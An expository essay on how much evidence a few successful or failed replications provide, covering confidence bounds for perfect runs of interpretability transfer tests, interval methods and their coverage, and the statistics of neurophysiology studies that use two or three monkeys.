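# Statistical strength of small-sample evidence in interpretability

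## What a few successes or failures can show

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the detailed work starts with a single network. Researchers pick a behaviour, work out which internal parts produce it, and then check whether the same explanation holds for a few other inputs or networks. They often report the result as a count, such as the explanation holding in all five models or in none of them. Statisticians have studied counts like these for about a century, mostly for medicine or manufacturing, and most of the arithmetic fits on one page.

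Suppose a language model reliably closes any bracket it has opened. A research group proposes a *mechanism* for this, meaning the internal process that produces the behaviour, described precisely enough to test by experiment. One component writes a signal for "bracket open", and a later component reads the signal and makes a closing bracket more likely. Those two components and the connection between them form the *circuit*. The group tests this with an *intervention*, a change to the network's internal activity that shows how that activity affects the output. One kind, *patching*, copies in activity from another run, such as a run on a sentence without any bracket. If the proposed mechanism is right, the closing bracket should disappear.

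It does disappear, so the group repeats the experiment on five other models, and the mechanism passes each time. Each repetition is a *transfer test*, a test of whether a mechanism found in one case also operates in another prompt, task or model. How much should five passes out of five change anyone's expectations about a sixth model?

### Units, populations and the binomial model

Any answer depends on what the group counted and on what it wants to draw a conclusion about. The thing that counts as one case is the *unit*: here a model, elsewhere a prompt, a training run or a whole model family. The *population* is the stated collection of units that the conclusion covers, for instance all openly available language models above a certain size. The unknown number of interest is the *transfer rate* p, the probability that a transfer test succeeds on a unit drawn at random from that population.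 (It can differ from the share of units that really have the mechanism, since a test can err.)

The same count can support different conclusions depending on the unit counted. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* uses the example of a proofreader who has found no typing errors so far. A reader objected that it seems absurd for 200 clean pages and 200 clean sentences to give the same figure, an error probability below 1.5%. Cook replied that the two figures refer to different probabilities, one for a page and one for a sentence. By the same reasoning, 200 successful prompts in one model support a claim about prompts in that model, but they count as only one case in support of a claim about models.

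With the unit fixed, the standard description of the count is the binomial model. If each of n tests succeeds with probability p, then the probability of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests succeed. For a perfect run k equals n, and the expression shrinks to p^n. A mechanism with a transfer rate of 0.9 passes five tests in a row with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. At a rate of 0.7 the chance is still 17%, and at 0.5 it is 3%.

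The model rests on two assumptions. The first is independence, meaning that once p is fixed, the result on one unit carries no information about the result on another. Five models that share training data or an architecture may well pass or fail together, in which case five tests provide less information than five independent ones would. This problem becomes acute when researchers count thousands of transfers among eight models. The second assumption is a common success rate. Models can differ in how likely they are to pass, as long as researchers draw them at random, because each draw then succeeds with the population's average probability. The problem arises when researchers test whatever models they have to hand. A commenter on Cook's article gave the example of proofreading a book: if the early chapters had more editing than the late ones, a clean beginning is a poor guide to the rest,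 so the proofreader should sample pages at random.

The count should also exclude the model in which the group first found the mechanism. The group built its explanation to fit that model, so the explanation was almost certain to succeed there whatever the transfer rate. Excluding that model leaves five successes out of five rather than six out of six.

### The lower bound after a perfect run

No finite run of successes can exclude every rate below 1. What it can do is make low rates implausible, and a conventional line for "implausible" is 5%. So the task is to find the rate at which a perfect run would be a one-in-twenty event:

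p^n = 0.05, and hence p = 0.05^(1/n).

If all five of five independent trials show transfer, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the transfer rate is about 0.55. At that rate, five successes in a row would occur about 5% of the time, and at any lower rate they would be rarer.

| Successes out of tests | Lower bound on transfer rate | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 2/2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
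| 3/3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5/5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10/10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 20/20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 59/59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Five successes out of five are compatible with a mechanism that fails in nearly half of the population. This is weak evidence that language models in general use the mechanism, but fairly strong evidence against the view that it is a quirk of one network, since a transfer rate of 10% would produce five successes in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. If one of the five tests had failed, the lower bound on the success rate would drop from about 0.55 to 0.34, the rate at which four or more successes out of five have a probability of 5%.

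A well-known shortcut approximates the right-hand column. If q is the failure rate, the condition is (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and quote Hanley and Lippman-Hand's wording: "the upper 95% confidence limit of a 0/n rate is approximately 3/n". At n = 20 the rule gives 15% against an exact 14%, a negligible difference, but at n = 5 it gives 60% against 45%, and at n = 2 it gives an impossible 150%. For the very small counts common in interpretability, the exact root is the better choice, and any calculator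 can compute it.

Medical examples show that the risk of a serious complication can still be high when none has been reported. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury with loss of a limb or death. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. Hanley and Lippman-Hand use the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new agent without any reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Lowering that limit to the old agent's 0.15% would require about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

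The same arithmetic applies to a mechanism that never transfers. If a transfer test fails on all n units, the upper bound on the transfer rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so zero successes out of five are compatible with a rate as high as 0.45. Whether the failed tests could have detected the mechanism is a separate question, which matters for attention-head roles that failed to transfer.

A group that plans its tests in advance can run the formula backwards. To show with confidence C that the transfer rate is at least R, by means of a run without a single failure, it needs R^n to be no larger than 1 − C. That gives

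n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

| Target rate R | Tests at 90% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Five tests, all successful, are the minimum needed to show at 95% confidence that a mechanism transfers more often than not. If "nearly always" means in at least 95% of the population, then showing that a mechanism nearly always transfers takes 59 tests with no failures, or 93 tests in all if one fails.

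### Confidence, credibility and three intervals for 5/5

The 95% in a confidence bound describes the procedure over many uses. If many groups each drew their own random units, ran their tests and computed a bound the same way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or below the true rate. A single bound is either above the true rate or not, and the method doesn't give a probability for either case. Cook says in a reply to a reader that one cannot use the word "probably" about the true rate p in frequentist statistics, the school to which confidence intervals belong.

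The level also depends on which errors the group wants to guard against. The bound of 0.55 puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because the only worry was that the rate might be lower than it looks. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end. The standard version is the *exact interval*, or Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. For k successes, its lower end is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. With five successes out of five, the lower end solves p^5 = 0.025, which gives 0.48, and the upper end is 1.

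Five passes in five attempts give a lower limit of 0.55 with a one-sided 95% bound and 0.48 with a two-sided 95% interval, and both are correct. After a perfect run, the upper limit is 1 with either method, so the 2.5% reserved for that side goes unused and the two-sided interval is equivalent to a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. The one-sided figure is legitimate if the group decided beforehand to ask only how low the rate could be. If the group would have reported a two-sided interval after a mixed result, but switches to the one-sided bound because the result was perfect, the 95% guarantee no longer applies. The rule of three is also one-sided, and its two-sided counterpart would be about 3.7/n.

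The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, starts from a normal approximation. In large samples the observed proportion, here written p̂, scatters around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and in 95% of samples it falls within z = 1.96 standard deviations of p. Wilson's interval collects every p for which that holds. Its ends solve

(p̂ − p)² = z² · p(1 − p)/n.

When every trial succeeds, p̂ = 1. Dividing both sides by 1 − p then gives 1 − p = z²p/n, so the lower end of the interval is p = n/(n + z²). With n = 5 and z² = 3.84, the lower end is 5/8.84, or about 0.57.

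A Bayesian analysis treats the unknown rate as having a probability distribution. It starts from a *prior*, which describes what one believed before the tests, and updates it with the data. The result is a *credible interval*, a range that contains the unknown rate with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. Beta distributions, with density proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1), are convenient priors for rates because the update only adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. A uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After five successes and no failures it becomes Beta(6, 1), under which the probability that the rate lies below p is p^6. Setting p^6 to 0.025 and to 0.975 gives a 95% credible interval from 0.54 to 0.996. If the excluded 5% is all placed below the interval, the lower limit is 0.61, which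 is also the one-sided 95% confidence bound for six successes in six tests, so the uniform prior has the same effect on this limit as one extra success.

Only the Bayesian calculation gives a direct answer about the sixth model. The chance that the next test succeeds is the mean of the updated distribution, a/(a + b), which is 6/7 or 86%. Forecasts for several tests use the *beta-binomial*, which averages the binomial model over the remaining uncertainty about p. After n straight successes from a uniform prior, the chance that the next m tests all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After five successes, the chance of five more in a row is 6/11, or 55%, and the chance of twenty more is 23%. Someone who reads "5/5" as "this always works" would probably put both figures much higher. The chance falls towards zero as m grows because a uniform prior assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly 1.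 A prior for universal claims has to give that rate some probability explicitly, as will be necessary for the work on modular addition in repeatedly trained networks.

All these figures depend on the prior, and with a perfect count they depend on it heavily. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors that statisticians regard as "noninformative", meaning that they should have little effect on the result. These include the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and the limiting case Beta(0, 0), which is not a proper probability distribution. They found that when an event has not occurred in ten trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability ranges from nearly zero to 0.238, depending on which prior Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1, is used. This happens because priors with small a concentrate probability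 near 0 and near 1, and a perfect count rules out most of the probability at one end while leaving it at the other. For five passes out of five, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior raises the one-sided limit from 0.61 to 0.69 and the chance that a sixth model passes from 86% to 92%.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should put real knowledge into the prior. In the contrast-agent example, they centred the prior on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and gave it a weight equivalent to 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%, less than a tenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three. A modest amount of prior information lowered the limit this much, but radiologists had a long record with the old agent to draw on. A group that finds a new mechanism seldom has a record of how often similar mechanisms transfer. Until someone compiles one,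 an informative prior in interpretability will mostly reflect the group's own optimism, and a uniform prior has the advantage that readers can see what went into it.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a confidence bound as a best guess. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the test's false-positive rate, the probability that a healthy child tests positive. With that "cautious" figure, the calculated chance that she had the disorder was less than 2%. With the mean of a distribution based on expert judgement and the same record, it was just over 5%. A bound that is cautious for one quantity can therefore make an estimate calculated from it less cautious. Similarly, after 5 successes in 5 trials,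 0.55 is a lower bound on the transfer rate but a poor estimate of it.

### Why the usual error bars vanish

The commonest way to put an error bar on a proportion is the normal-approximation interval, or Wald interval. It begins from the same approximation as Wilson's but replaces the unknown p in the standard deviation with the observed proportion:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When every test succeeds, p̂ is 1, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. When every test fails, it runs from 0 to 0. One success in one test would therefore give the same interval as a thousand successes in a thousand tests. According to the abstract of *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, the usual approximate methods are inapplicable in this setting.

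The ordinary bootstrap also fails when all the outcomes are the same. It draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, computes the proportion of successes in each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the observed data are five successes, every new sample also consists of five successes, so every proportion is 1 and the interval has zero width, no matter how many samples are drawn.

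With mixed results, the normal interval can also extend below 0 or above 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens when the observed proportion, or its complement, is below 1/(1 + n/z²). (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) For n = 5 the threshold is 0.43, so every mixed result gives an interval that includes impossible rates. Four successes out of five, for example, give 0.45 to 1.15. If all five tests succeed or all fail, the interval is a single point, so no outcome of five tests gives a sensible interval.

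For comparison, these are the 95% intervals that the various methods give for five successes out of five:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1 | 1 |
| Exact, two-sided | 0.48 | 1 |
| Uniform prior, two-sided | 0.54 | 0.996 |
| Exact, one-sided | 0.55 | 1 |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0.57 | 1 |

### What the simulations found

An interval method should have the right *coverage*, the proportion of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. For a 95% interval, that proportion should be 95%. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for evaluations of language models. A benchmark may have only a few dozen questions, and each answer is right or wrong, so the statistical problem is the same as for transfer tests. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets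 at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. For each dataset, they computed intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers, and the standard errors in coverage were around 0.001 or less.

The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior stayed close to the nominal level at every sample size. The exact interval contained the true rate more often than its nominal level and was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

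Their design makes it easy to see how much of the normal interval's poor coverage comes from perfect and zero scores. When the true rate is uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so 2 out of n + 1 datasets have a score of 0/n or n/n. In those datasets the normal interval is a single point and misses the true rate, which limits its coverage to at most 50% with three questions, 82% with ten and 94% with thirty. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may be rare in benchmark practice, and present them as a symptom of a wider failure. In reports on transferred mechanisms, however, "all of them" and "none of them" are ordinary results, so these scores account for most of the problem.

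Two other studies also found the normal interval unreliable for small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, describe its coverage as "chaotic" and reject the textbook advice on when it is safe to use. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or the one from the Jeffreys prior. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 with true rates between 0.5 and 0.95. At high rates and sample sizes under 50, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and in some cases fell to 60% or lower. Anglin also found that adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling raised the bootstrap's coverage to about 95% or above. For five successes out of five, this adjusted bootstrap gives an interval from 0.57 to 1, practically the same as Wilson's.

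### The case for the exact interval

The advice against the exact interval is based on average performance. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates from a uniform distribution, which is also what the Bayesian interval in their comparison assumes, so its average coverage had to be correct. To address this, they ran further simulations with other distributions and with rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Under the other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, but less so as the data grew. The recommendation therefore does not depend on the interval's assumption matching the simulated distribution. But a research group is estimating a single unknown rate, and a method that performs well on average can still have too little coverage at that rate.

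Five tests can produce only six success counts, zero to five, so one can calculate an interval method's coverage at any given rate by hand. The coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain that rate.

| True transfer rate | Normal | Wilson | Uniform prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 80.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
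| 0.90 | 40.1% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.95 | 22.5% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The normal interval is too unreliable to use at high rates. The coverage of Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval is close to 95% but sometimes drops below it. The exact interval is defined so that its coverage is at least 95% at any rate and sample size. Its coverage never fell below 95% in Anglin's simulations either, though the interval was slightly wider. Anglin considers the exact interval, Wilson's interval and a simplified relative of Wilson's all reasonable.

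The argument for the exact method is stronger for perfect runs than these averages suggest. The lower limit matters most for a result like 5/5, and Wilson's approximation is least conservative there. It gives a lower limit of 0.57 (0.5655 before rounding), and a true success rate at that limit should produce a perfect run 2.5% of the time. It actually does so 5.8% of the time (0.5655^5). The corresponding figure is 8.4% for three tests and 11.7% for two, so the error grows as the sample shrinks. Wilson's two-sided limit for 5/5 is even higher than the exact one-sided bound, although a two-sided limit should be more cautious.

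For a benchmark with 50 questions and a middling score, the choice between these methods matters little, and it is reasonable to prefer Wilson's narrower interval. The exact bound is better when the claim is that a mechanism transfers at or above a given rate and the evidence is two, three or five tests without a failure. The bound is easy to compute, and its 95% confidence level holds whatever the true rate is, provided that the tests were independent and the units were drawn at random from the population in the claim.

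## Replication in two or three monkeys

Neurophysiologists who record from the brains of awake monkeys have long published findings from two or three animals, all of which showed the effect. Training an animal is slow, and ethical principles commit laboratories to using as few animals as possible, so a typical study takes many measurements from each of two monkeys. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses data from 75 recording sessions with one macaque and 66 with another. The researchers did not calculate a sample size in advance, and they report that all key findings replicated in both animals.

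Monkey studies use a second animal to replicate the result from the first. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* justifies using two animals as the smallest number that can demonstrate reproducibility. Bonini Lab's *3Rs implementation*, a primate laboratory's statement on animal welfare, describes replication in a second animal as the standard in the literature. In *The representation of time windows in primate auditory cortex*, the researchers had consistent results from three macaques and saw no ethical justification for training more.

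*What to do if N is two?* (Fries and Maris, 2021) quotes a saying from monkey research, "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth," and argues that a second monkey supports much less than readers assume. Interpretability researchers who repeat an experiment in a second model face the same problem, because thousands of prompts in each model can't show how much models differ.

### Neurons as units, animals as units

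Suppose a laboratory records 100 neurons in one monkey, each under two conditions, A and B. On average the neurons fire faster in B, and a t-test, which compares the average difference with the scatter around it, gives a p-value below 0.05. If the average difference over all the neurons the laboratory could have recorded in this monkey were zero, a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time. The laboratory therefore concludes that the difference exists in this monkey's neurons as a whole.

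Now suppose that 60 of the neurons come from one monkey and 40 from another. Researchers commonly pool them and run a single t-test on all 100. Fries and Maris point out that this test is still about a population of neurons, with 60% from the first monkey and 40% from the second. It could even give a significant result when only one monkey has the effect. If the first monkey's neurons fire 10 pulses per second faster in B and the second monkey's don't change, the pooled average still rises by 6 pulses per second, which can easily be significant with 100 neurons.

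Statisticians call this *fixed-effect* inference. Its conclusion covers only the animals in the study, however many there are. *Random-effect* inference treats the animals as a random draw from a population. For this test, the laboratory averages over the neurons within each animal and tests those averages, so the sample size drops from 100 neurons to 2 animals.

### A t-test with two animals

A random-effect test across two animals is mathematically possible, but it rarely detects anything. The t-statistic is

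T = √N · M/s,

where N is the number of animals, M is the average effect in the sample and s is the standard deviation of the effect across animals. For two animals with effects x₁ and x₂ in the same direction, this simplifies to

T = (x₁ + x₂)/|x₁ − x₂|.

With two monkeys, T has to exceed 12.7 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, so the two effects must be nearly identical. In Fries and Maris's example, the first monkey's firing rate rises by 100%, from 10 to 20 pulses per second. For a significant result, the second monkey's rate then has to rise by between 85% and 117% (they give the upper limit as 115%). If it rises by 300%, T is only 2 and the result is not significant, although a larger increase is hardly evidence against an effect.

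The chance of detecting a real effect is correspondingly small. Suppose the effects in the population follow a normal distribution whose mean equals its standard deviation, which researchers would usually call a large effect. A two-sided test on two animals would reach significance about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if the average effect were zero. To reach significance 80% of the time, the customary target, the mean would have to be about 11.5 times the standard deviation. Fries and Maris say that at least five animals are needed for significance if the average effect in the sample equals its standard deviation, which is correct for a one-sided test, but a two-sided test requires seven.

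A *sign test* counts only the direction of each effect, not its size. If both directions were equally likely, all N animals would show the predicted one with probability 0.5^N. That is 25% for two animals, 6.25% for four and 3.1% for five, so a one-sided sign test can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than five. A two-sided test also counts the case where all the animals show the opposite direction, which doubles the probability and raises the minimum to six.

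### Significant results in every animal

Many laboratories test each animal separately and report that the effect was significant in both. This does support a conclusion about the population, and *conjunction analysis*, which Friston, Holmes and Worsley (1999) set out in *How Many Subjects Constitute a Study?*, gives a way to calculate how strong it is. The quantity of interest is the *prevalence* γ, the share of the population that really has the effect. (Fries and Maris call it typicality.)

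The calculation needs two properties of the test within each animal: its false-positive rate α and its *sensitivity* β, the probability of a significant result when the effect is present. A randomly drawn animal has the effect and gives a significant result with probability βγ. It lacks the effect and gives a significant result anyway with probability α(1 − γ). For N independent animals, therefore,

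P(all N significant) = [α(1 − γ) + βγ]^N = [α + (β − α)γ]^N.

As with the exact bound on a transfer rate, the lower bound on γ is the value at which a perfect run would have a probability of 5%:

0.05 = [α + (β − α)γ]^N, and hence γ = (0.05^(1/N) − α)/(β − α).

Fries and Maris set α to 0.05 and β to 1. For two animals, this gives (0.224 − 0.05)/0.95, or 0.18.

| Animals, all significant | Lower bound on rate of significant results | Lower bound on prevalence |
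|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Significant results in each of two monkeys are thus compatible with an effect that 82% of monkeys lack. Fries and Maris propose 0.5 as the lowest useful bound, because at least half of the population then has the effect, and reaching it takes five animals. A single negative result lowers the bound considerably. In the follow-up *Would you agree if N is three?* (2025), Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues, including Fries and Maris, calculate a bound of 0.09 for two significant results out of three and 0.31 for four out of five. They recommend that any study with two or three animals report this bound alongside its results.

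Recording more neurons from each animal hardly helps, because the number of animals limits what can be concluded about the population. More neurons allow a stricter test with a smaller α, but even with α at zero the bound for two animals is only √0.05, or about 0.22. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2016), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, derive the same maximum for human brain imaging, 0.05^(1/N) with N subjects.

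### Why the sensitivity is set to one

Assuming that the test never misses an effect sounds optimistic, but for this purpose it is the cautious choice. β appears in the denominator of the formula, so a lower sensitivity gives a higher bound on the prevalence. For two significant results in two animals, with α at 0.05:

| Assumed sensitivity β | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
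| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.22 | 1 |

A poor test misses many of the animals that have the effect, so two detections in two attempts would be surprising unless the effect were very common. If the sensitivity were below 0.22, two detections would have a probability under 5% even if every monkey had the effect, and the formula would give an impossible prevalence above 1. Nobody knows the true sensitivity, so a laboratory free to assume any value could get whatever prevalence it wanted by claiming its test was bad. Setting the sensitivity β to 1 gives a bound that is valid whatever the true sensitivity is.

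Fries and Maris go further and write that choosing any β below one would make the bound increase without limit. This is too strong, since the table shows that the bound changes only slightly between β = 1 and β = 0.8. Psarou and colleagues write more carefully that the bound increases without limit if β is *arbitrarily* low. They also lowered the sensitivity to 0.5 and the false-positive rate to 0.01. Both changes raise the bound, but it still stayed below 0.5 for two animals out of two, so their conclusion about two animals doesn't depend on a perfect test.

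### One animal as an existence proof

Fries and Maris conclude from this analysis that journals should accept single-monkey studies. If results from two animals support a useful conclusion only about those two, the second adds little, and leaving it out would halve the number of animals in most studies. One animal is enough to prove that an effect exists, which they illustrate by asking how many talking dogs an editor would want before accepting a report of one.

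A single animal can be enough to reject the *global null* hypothesis, that no animal in the population has the effect. The p-value is the false-positive rate of the test in that animal, which the laboratory can make as small as it likes by setting a stricter threshold. Psarou and colleagues contrast this with the *majority null* hypothesis, that the prevalence is below 50%. With α at 0.05, the p-value for the majority null is 0.53 after one significant animal, 0.28 after two and 0.14 after three, and it drops below 0.05 only when five out of five animals show the effect.

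They also point out that requiring significance in every animal means discarding many real effects. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, three animals that all have the effect will all give significant results only 73% of the time (0.9³).

The dog example is persuasive because everyone is confident that no dog can talk, so one talking dog would prove them wrong. Few findings in neurophysiology are like this. When a laboratory reports that neurons in some area fire faster before a choice, most readers are interested because they take it to be true of monkeys in general, but rejecting the global null doesn't establish that. A single-animal study is still worth publishing, but its title and abstract should be about that animal.

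The existence proof also depends on the experiment having measured what the researchers think it measured. A t-test across neurons accounts for random variation between neurons, but it cannot detect a misplaced electrode or a monkey that solved the task in an unusual way. A stricter significance threshold would not help with these errors, but testing a second animal might.

### Estimating the prevalence directly

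A random-effect test with plenty of subjects doesn't always establish prevalence either. Allefeld and colleagues show this for studies in which a classifier predicts from a brain scan which of two things a person was looking at. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers commonly ran a t-test across people to see whether the average accuracy was above 50%, and took a significant result to mean that the effect was typical. But a person's true accuracy can't be below 50%, because a scan with no information about what the person saw still gives chance accuracy. The true average is therefore above 50% even if only a small minority of people have the effect, so the t-test amounts to a test of the global null, that nobody has it.

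Their alternative is to test hypotheses about the prevalence itself. They take the subject with the weakest result, whose p-value is p, and calculate the lower bound

γ₀ = (0.05^(1/N) − p)/(1 − p).

This is the conjunction formula with β set to 1 and p in place of α. Allefeld and colleagues applied the method to scans from twelve people who had looked at objects from four categories, and corrected for the large number of brain locations tested. They rejected the global null in about 27% of locations, and in about half of those the lower bound reached 0.70, the highest value possible with their settings. They propose calling an effect "typical" if a majority of the population has it. They also note that no statistical test can show that an effect is present in everyone. A bound of 0.99 is possible in principle, but the test would then have very low sensitivity.

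A lower bound is not an estimate, as Winkler and colleagues warned about bounds in general. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, provide one. They write the probability of a significant result as θ = α + (1 − α)γ and start from a uniform prior on the prevalence. After k significant results among n subjects, the updated distribution of θ is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), restricted to values between α and 1. The most probable prevalence is

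(k/n − α)/(1 − α).

If 24 out of 30 people show an effect, this gives (0.80 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.79, with a 96% credible interval from 0.61 to 0.91. (They chose 96% to emphasise that the conventional 95% is arbitrary.)

Ince and colleagues redefine γ as the share of the population in which this particular test would detect a real effect, so they do not need to know the test's sensitivity. This γ excludes people whose effect is too small for the test to detect, so the share who have the effect at all may be higher.

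One of their simulations shows that an effect can be common in a population even when its average is zero. They generated data for 50 people, with 500 trials each, from a population where some people have a positive effect, others have a negative one, and the average is zero. A t-test across people correctly found no average effect. But 32 of the 50 had a significant effect when tested individually, which gives an estimated prevalence of 0.62, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.76. Reporting only the t-test would have missed an effect that most of the population probably has.

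They overstate their case in one comparison. They say that two significant results out of five people is stronger evidence than a t-test across 50 people with a p-value of 0.008, and give a p-value of 0.0012 for this result under the global null. But 0.0012 is the probability of three or more significant results. The probability of two or more is 0.023, which matches the figure in Psarou and colleagues' table and is weaker evidence than the t-test. Their comparison would be correct for three out of five.

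When the same method is applied to two monkeys that both show an effect, the 95% lower limit on the prevalence is 0.34. Conjunction analysis needs three monkeys to reach that value, because the uniform prior again acts like one extra success. The probability that a majority of monkeys have the effect is 86%. This looks much stronger than the lower bound of 0.18 that conjunction analysis gives for two monkeys, partly because the prior alone puts the probability at 50%. A third positive monkey would raise the probability to 92%, and five in total would raise it to 98%. For a single monkey, the formula gives 73%, but *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, a later article on the method, lists among the method's limitations that it can't be applied to data from a single participant.

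An 86% chance is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to build its next experiment on the finding, but it is too low to support a claim about monkeys in general. The chance would be lower for anyone who initially doubted the effect.

### How much monkeys differ

The main published defence of using two or three animals, Laurens's 2022 preprint *The statistical power of three monkeys*, assumes instead that most animals would give the same qualitative result in a given experiment, and that the rest are "outliers" because of unusual anatomy, unusual behaviour or a technical error. The purpose of extra animals is then to avoid mistaking an outlier for the norm. If 10% of animals are outliers of a single kind, a study of one animal reaches the wrong conclusion 10% of the time. With two animals, both are outliers only 1% of the time, but they disagree 18% of the time, which leaves the question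 open. A majority vote among three animals always gives a verdict, and is wrong 2.8% of the time. Laurens therefore favours accepting a result that at least two out of three animals show. To save animals, a laboratory can test two and add the third only if they disagree.

Laurens accepts the mathematics of conjunction analysis but disagrees about what it implies. If there are no false positives, finding the same result in two animals shows that it holds for at least 22% of the population, compared with 5% for one animal. Laurens considers this improvement worthwhile, and also values being able to rule out rare aberrations.

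All of this depends on the share of outliers, which Laurens assumed rather than measured. If there is only one kind of outlier and its share is ω, the majority of three animals is wrong with probability 3ω² − 2ω³. When two animals agree, they are both wrong with probability ω²/(ω² + (1 − ω)²).

| Share of outliers | One animal wrong | Majority of three wrong | Two that agree are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
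| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 30.8% |

Laurens's examples have outlier shares of 10% and 20%. In the 20% examples, the outliers are of three different kinds. They seldom outvote the normal result, because at least two animals in the sample would have to be outliers of the same kind. With shares of 10%, 5% and 5%, the majority rule is wrong about 4% of the time. Psarou and colleagues split the same 20% into two kinds, with shares of 15% and 5%, and the error rose to 6.8%. With a single kind of outlier, they found that the error exceeds 5% once more than about 13% of animals are outliers.

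Psarou and colleagues conclude that the majority rule works only if at least 87% of animals give the same result, and that anyone who already knows this needs only one animal. The 87% threshold is right if there is a single kind of outlier, but it doesn't follow that one animal is enough. A laboratory that knows 87% of animals agree still has to find out what they agree on, and if it tests one animal, it will be wrong 13% of the time. Psarou and colleagues reject the majority rule when its error rate exceeds 5%, so they can't consistently accept 13% from one animal. If outliers are that rare, a second and third animal are useful.

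Laurens's model also treats the animals as independent. An electrode may be misplaced in one monkey by chance, but two monkeys in the same laboratory usually share the task, equipment and analysis code. An error in any of these can give the same wrong result in both monkeys, even if unusual animals are rare. A replication in another laboratory would protect better against such errors, even with one animal.

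We would need data to know whether monkeys vary as little as Laurens supposes, and the answer probably differs between experiments. The increase in a visual area's activity when a picture appears should vary less between monkeys than the strategy they adopt in a complicated game. Researchers could estimate this variation by collecting the results of individual animals from many studies, but published studies are a biased sample. Psarou and colleagues know of many datasets from single monkeys that remain unpublished only because nobody confirmed them in a second monkey, often for ordinary reasons such as the end of a work contract. If laboratories also tend to hold back results that differed between two monkeys, the pairs in published studies will agree more often than pairs of monkeys in general.

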